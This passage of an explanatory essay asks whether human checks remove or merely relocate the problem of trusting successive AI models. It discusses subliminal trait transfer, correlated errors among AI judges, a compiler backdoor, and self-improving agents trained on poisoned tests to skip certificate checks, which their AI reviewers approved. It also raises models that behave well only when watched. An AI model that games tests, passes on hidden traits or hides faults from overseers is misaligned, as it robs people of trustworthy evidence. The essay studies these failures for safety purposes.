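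OpenAI proposed a limit of that kind on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the limits could change as confidence in safety methods grew. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI adds that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

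This proposal addresses the second condition more directly than the others, because it would stop the series before the judges could no longer judge. Its weak point is measurement. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a model might gain dangerous abilities while its perplexity hardly changed. Nobody has shown that any particular score marks the point at which people can no longer follow what a model is doing.

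### Competition and verification

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI says that its September halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both want common rules. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI wants them so that companies that take longer to test their systems don't lose out to faster ones.

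A joint pause would keep any one company from falling behind its rivals. Anthropic said in June that it would slow down if every rival did the same. Such an agreement would need verification, because each company would gain by continuing in secret. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, dismissed the June pledge as one that Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. The November delay avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on rivals. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products, and Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support.

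Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to continue. It also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule, although a tool that makes training more reliable could easily serve other purposes too. The best outside evidence is the company's October stock-market prospectus, which told investors it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches believes the schedule really did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could give the public similar grounds for confidence in Anthropic's other claims, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

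Some critics think even a well-verified American slowdown would be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants an international slowdown to be negotiated. If China refused, he would want the companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He wants talks with China and welcomes the White House's agreement with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

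Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy adds to the pressure the company complains about. Anthropic hopes to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but staying in the lead also pushes its rivals to build faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension and thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Companies, states and the federal government disagree about whether a national law should override stricter state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states may exceed. Until Congress acts, companies decide the length of each interval. Anthropic has added six weeks, which is at most an eighth of the extra year or two that Amodei says could make the difference.

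## Whether human checks remove the problem of trust or move it

An extra year or two would give judges more time, but they would still need good grounds for approving a model. MIRI originally asked how an AI could be justified in approving a more capable successor. If people do the approving, they can't foresee what the successor will do either. They have to rely on general reasons, such as how the developer trained the model, how it behaved in tests and what researchers found inside it. According to what might be called the relocation argument, human checks only move the problem of trust to people, who must still explain why these reasons are good enough.

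The agent A1 got stuck because it reasoned from the same axioms as the successor it was judging. People don't reason within one fixed set of axioms, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't keep them from approving a system as capable as themselves. But their approval still needs to be justified, and avoiding this obstacle doesn't justify it.

### A chain of judges

Suppose people examine generation 1 thoroughly and accept it. Generation 2 produces more work than they can read, so they use generation 1 to help examine it, and they examine each later generation with help from the one before. By generation 6, their confidence rests mostly on a report from generation 5, which they trust because of a report from generation 4, and so on back to their own examination of generation 1. Anthropic already does some of this, since Claude models do much of the work of auditing new Claude models.

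This regress is finite because it begins with a model that people examined themselves, but each step from one generation to the next is a weak point. When people accepted generation 5, they mainly learned that it does its own work well. They now need it to notice flaws in a more capable model and report them honestly, and a model that does its own work well could still be bad at that.

Programmers have faced a version of this regress for decades. A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions that a machine can run, and developers often build each new version of a compiler with the previous one. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, recall a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how to exploit this with a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the login program. The compiler also copies its own malicious code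 into any new compiler it builds. Somebody could then remove every trace of that code from the readable version, build a new compiler from it with the old one, and still get a compromised compiler. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

### Ways to end the regress

Christiano argues that trust needs no axiom, because people can treat any judgement, including their own, as evidence and weigh it by its track record. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he gives the example of someone who learns both that they gave a statement a 49% chance and that the statement is true, and so starts believing it. An agent that trusts itself in this way never has to claim that all its beliefs are true, which A1 couldn't do. But Christiano says it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what exactly it knows once it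 has learned this.

A colleague's record is evidence of reliability because mistakes usually come to light. But if an AI auditor approves a successor with a flaw that nobody ever notices, the approval counts as a success in the auditor's record. A long record then shows how well the auditor finds flaws that would have surfaced anyway.

The regress could also end in results that people can verify, such as formal proofs, which a simple program can check no matter who wrote them. Many practical questions can also be checked, at least in part. For example, people can run a program to see whether it works, though this only tests the cases they try.

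Another possible way to end the regress is to use a tool that isn't an agent. A scanner that searches code for known insecure commands has no goals, so it has no reason to hide anything. But a person can tamper with such a tool so that it misleads its users, as happened with Thompson's compiler. A programmer could expose that tampering with an unrelated compiler. Both compilers would compile the suspect compiler's source code, and each resulting compiler would then compile the same source code again. If nobody had tampered with either original compiler, the final programs should be identical. AI developers can't do this with trained models, because two honest teams that followed the same training recipe with different tools would get different neural networks.

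### What Demski and colleagues prove

Abram Demski wants a theory of when people can justifiably trust AI. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The definition covers an AI and its successor, and also a person and an AI. For a person and an AI, the question is whether people who built an AI according to some proposal would have cause to wish they had built it differently. Demski and colleagues regard this as a version of the alignment problem, and perhaps even more important than whether AIs can trust one another.

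Their results concern agents that maximise expected utility and reason with probabilities instead of proofs. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such reasoning. These agents can still distrust themselves, though. Imagine a being that predicts people perfectly and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average:

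0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows standard decision theory refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore like to rewrite its later self to pay. Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which tells them to do whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

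They prove three theorems about when these agents would have no reason to prefer modifying themselves. The simplest concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, with an action for every situation it might meet. If outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, then for any plan that involves self-modification, an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without it. But this agent has already worked out everything it will do, so it doesn't have to trust a later self whose actions it can't predict.

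In another theorem, the agent decides about one situation at a time, which creates a new difficulty. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, red is the better bet, and it may settle for $5 when it could have had $10. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself. The theorem assumes that the agent never falls into such traps. Demski and colleagues call this a bold and unjustifiable assumption, because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

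The third theorem is closest to the problem of successors. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that its later self will follow the same decision rule, and this is enough for it not to modify that self. This result requires more assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one future response and can't trigger others. The agent's separate decisions must fit together, and outcomes must again not depend on whether it modified itself or behaved that way without modification. It must be certain which rule it will follow. Its estimate of how good its later choice will be must be at least as high as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

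These assumptions would be hard to meet for a person approving a trained model. The theorems use one set of goals and one set of beliefs throughout, but the person needs to find out whether the model's goals match their own. They also don't know what decision rule, if any, the model follows. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and say that such theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice.

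Their paper does raise a difficulty for Christiano's answer. They point out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. A track record helps most with decisions that people can observe and reverse, and less with a decision to give an AI generation a position from which nobody could remove it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

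A track record, a test or a tool helps people check a model only if it doesn't share that model's faults. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on a trait from the older model that appears nowhere in the text, an effect called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. After filtering out anything that wasn't in the right format, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the results. They trained a control copy on numbers from a model with no special instructions. When they asked for its favourite animal, the first copy often named the one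 its teacher loved.

Some effects were very large. One copy whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a simple classifier did barely better than chance at telling a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, so a person who reviewed the training data would have had no reason to object. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text despite aggressive filtering, though only two of the five traits it tested passed strongly.

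The effect is uneven. In the reproduction, one of three models showed almost none of it, and some animals became less popular after training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. When they trained the whole model, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the wording of the model's standing instructions. For example, one model was trained with its default instructions by a teacher model that favored wolves. It then named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only 13% when tested with none. Before this training, it had named wolves 9% of the time.

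These results are weak evidence that companies' models inherit traits in this way, but they suggest where to check for it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If a student and its teacher started as the same network, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters closer to the teacher's. The risk should therefore be greater between successive versions of one underlying model than when a company trains a new model from scratch.

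Earlier defences worked only if researchers knew which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues instead train the same model on several unrelated tasks written by one teacher model and compare how its parameters change. The changes that reflect skills vary from task to task, but an inherited trait should appear about equally in all of them. Researchers can then amplify the shared change until the trait becomes obvious, for example when the model mentions an animal in answers about something else. The method found the animal preferences without needing them specified in advance.

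The method always finds some common change, even if there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks, which Egan and colleagues think will usually be true. A habit of pleasing graders might be an exception, since it could help with any task that a grader marks.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge from a different company would avoid this kind of inheritance, but it might still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models do this. The basic idea is to compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

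similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they did so on 91%, their similarity score would be 0.5, and each would also be wrong on 55% of the questions the other got wrong, compared with 10% if their mistakes were unrelated. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

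Researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to thousands of hard questions, with no answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was because better models resemble each other, but a link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%.

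Using an AI judge from another company may help less over time. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The study used multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, and it doesn't establish what causes the trend. But if the trend continues, AI judges will miss more of the same things as the new models they check, just as people come to rely more on these judges.

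The same study also found that when a weak model labelled training data for a stronger one, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments, the stronger model improved more if the two tended to make different mistakes.

### Insecure habits that outlast clean tests

Roesner and Kohno ran the experiment, described earlier, in which a self-rewriting program learned from poisoned tests to skip certificate checks. They tried the attack on three such programs, then ran each program on ten ordinary tasks, three times per task. Two of them, SICA and Hyperagents, wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts, while versions that had improved themselves on clean tasks never did. The attack failed on the third, the Darwin Gödel Machine, until the researchers changed an instruction that had discouraged improvements tailored to particular tests. Even then, it worked with only one of the three language models they tried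 inside the program.

They also continued the self-improvement with other tests to see whether the habit would go away. The table shows how many of 30 later solutions were still insecure.

| Tests used in the further rounds | Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean versions of those tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests, plus one task on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
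| Tests designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks had little effect because code that skips the check still works when the certificate is genuine. The general security tests failed because their certificate task didn't mention secure web connections, so it often didn't trigger the fault. Only tests written by someone who already knew about the fault removed most of it, and only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction entirely.

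AI reviewers didn't help much. SICA has three of them examine every change it proposes to itself. When it ran on one language model, all three endorsed skipping the check everywhere because doing so raised the score. When it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SICA itself called the instruction to skip the check a "security anti-pattern" and suggested softening it, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was security. It approved the change in the first round, saying the tests required it, but insisted on a safe default in the next round, after which all the solutions were secure.

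These programs rewrote their own instructions and tools, not the language models inside them, and the researchers had chosen tests that would teach a bad habit. Several other faults they tried to plant didn't take hold. Still, the experiment shows how a fault can survive later checks that reward the same things as the checks that let it in. Pu and colleagues add that when a system can also revise its method of improvement, people need to reassess the checks themselves. They found that studies of such systems focus more on gains in ability than on whether the system still stays within its limits and people can still intervene.

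### What an independent check would catch

A check is independent of a model to the extent that it comes from a different source and rewards different things. Roesner and Kohno point out that ordinary code-analysis tools would easily have caught the missing certificate checks. Such a tool's results don't depend on whether the program passed its tests. People with an answer key, or results from the real world, would catch the factual mistakes that AI judges share with the models they judge.

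Inherited traits are harder to find because a judge has to know what to ask. In a research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, Quintin Pope warned that small biases could grow if each model chose or rewrote the training data for the next. A model slightly prejudiced against a group might discard favourable texts about it as implausible, and its successor would learn from what was left. He proposed collecting conversations from the old and new models, sorting them by theme, and looking for themes that come mostly from one model. If 90% of the positive statements about geese came from the new model, its developers would know that training had made it fonder of geese, without having thought to ask about them.

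This method would miss a trait that both models already had. To catch it, judges would need a model with a different origin, or people with a clear idea of how the model should behave. Even a fully independent check can fail if the model behaves well whenever someone might be watching or has never had an opportunity to do serious harm. In those cases, the evidence judges need doesn't exist yet, so adding more independent judges doesn't help.

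### What each conclusion requires

Human checks would remove the problem of trust only if people could confirm directly that a model has the property they care about, regardless of who or what built it. They can do this for properties that a proof can establish, but nobody has yet stated "acts well in unforeseen situations" in a form that could be proved.

A more modest conclusion is that human checks move the problem of trust to people, who can handle it with ordinary evidence, as they do when they trust surgeons and pilots. For this to work, a model's past behaviour has to be a good guide to its future behaviour, including when it gains new opportunities. Some of the evidence has to come from sources that don't share the model's faults. Flaws also have to be discovered often enough for judges to learn which of their methods work. OpenAI's evidence met these requirements well enough for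 the company to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but evidence about a model that hid its faults better might not meet them.

The third possibility is that the problem moves to people and remains unsolved. Even if every current model is trustworthy, this would happen if some future generation could pass every available check whether or not it was safe, and people had no other grounds for a decision. People who expect this don't have to count on a mathematical theory arriving in time. They could also refuse to build that generation until they had better ways to examine it, but they would need to be able to tell beforehand which generation it was.

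The right conclusion may vary by question, even for the same model. People might be able to verify that its code is secure and have good ordinary evidence that it doesn't flatter its users, but have no idea what it would do if it could overpower them.
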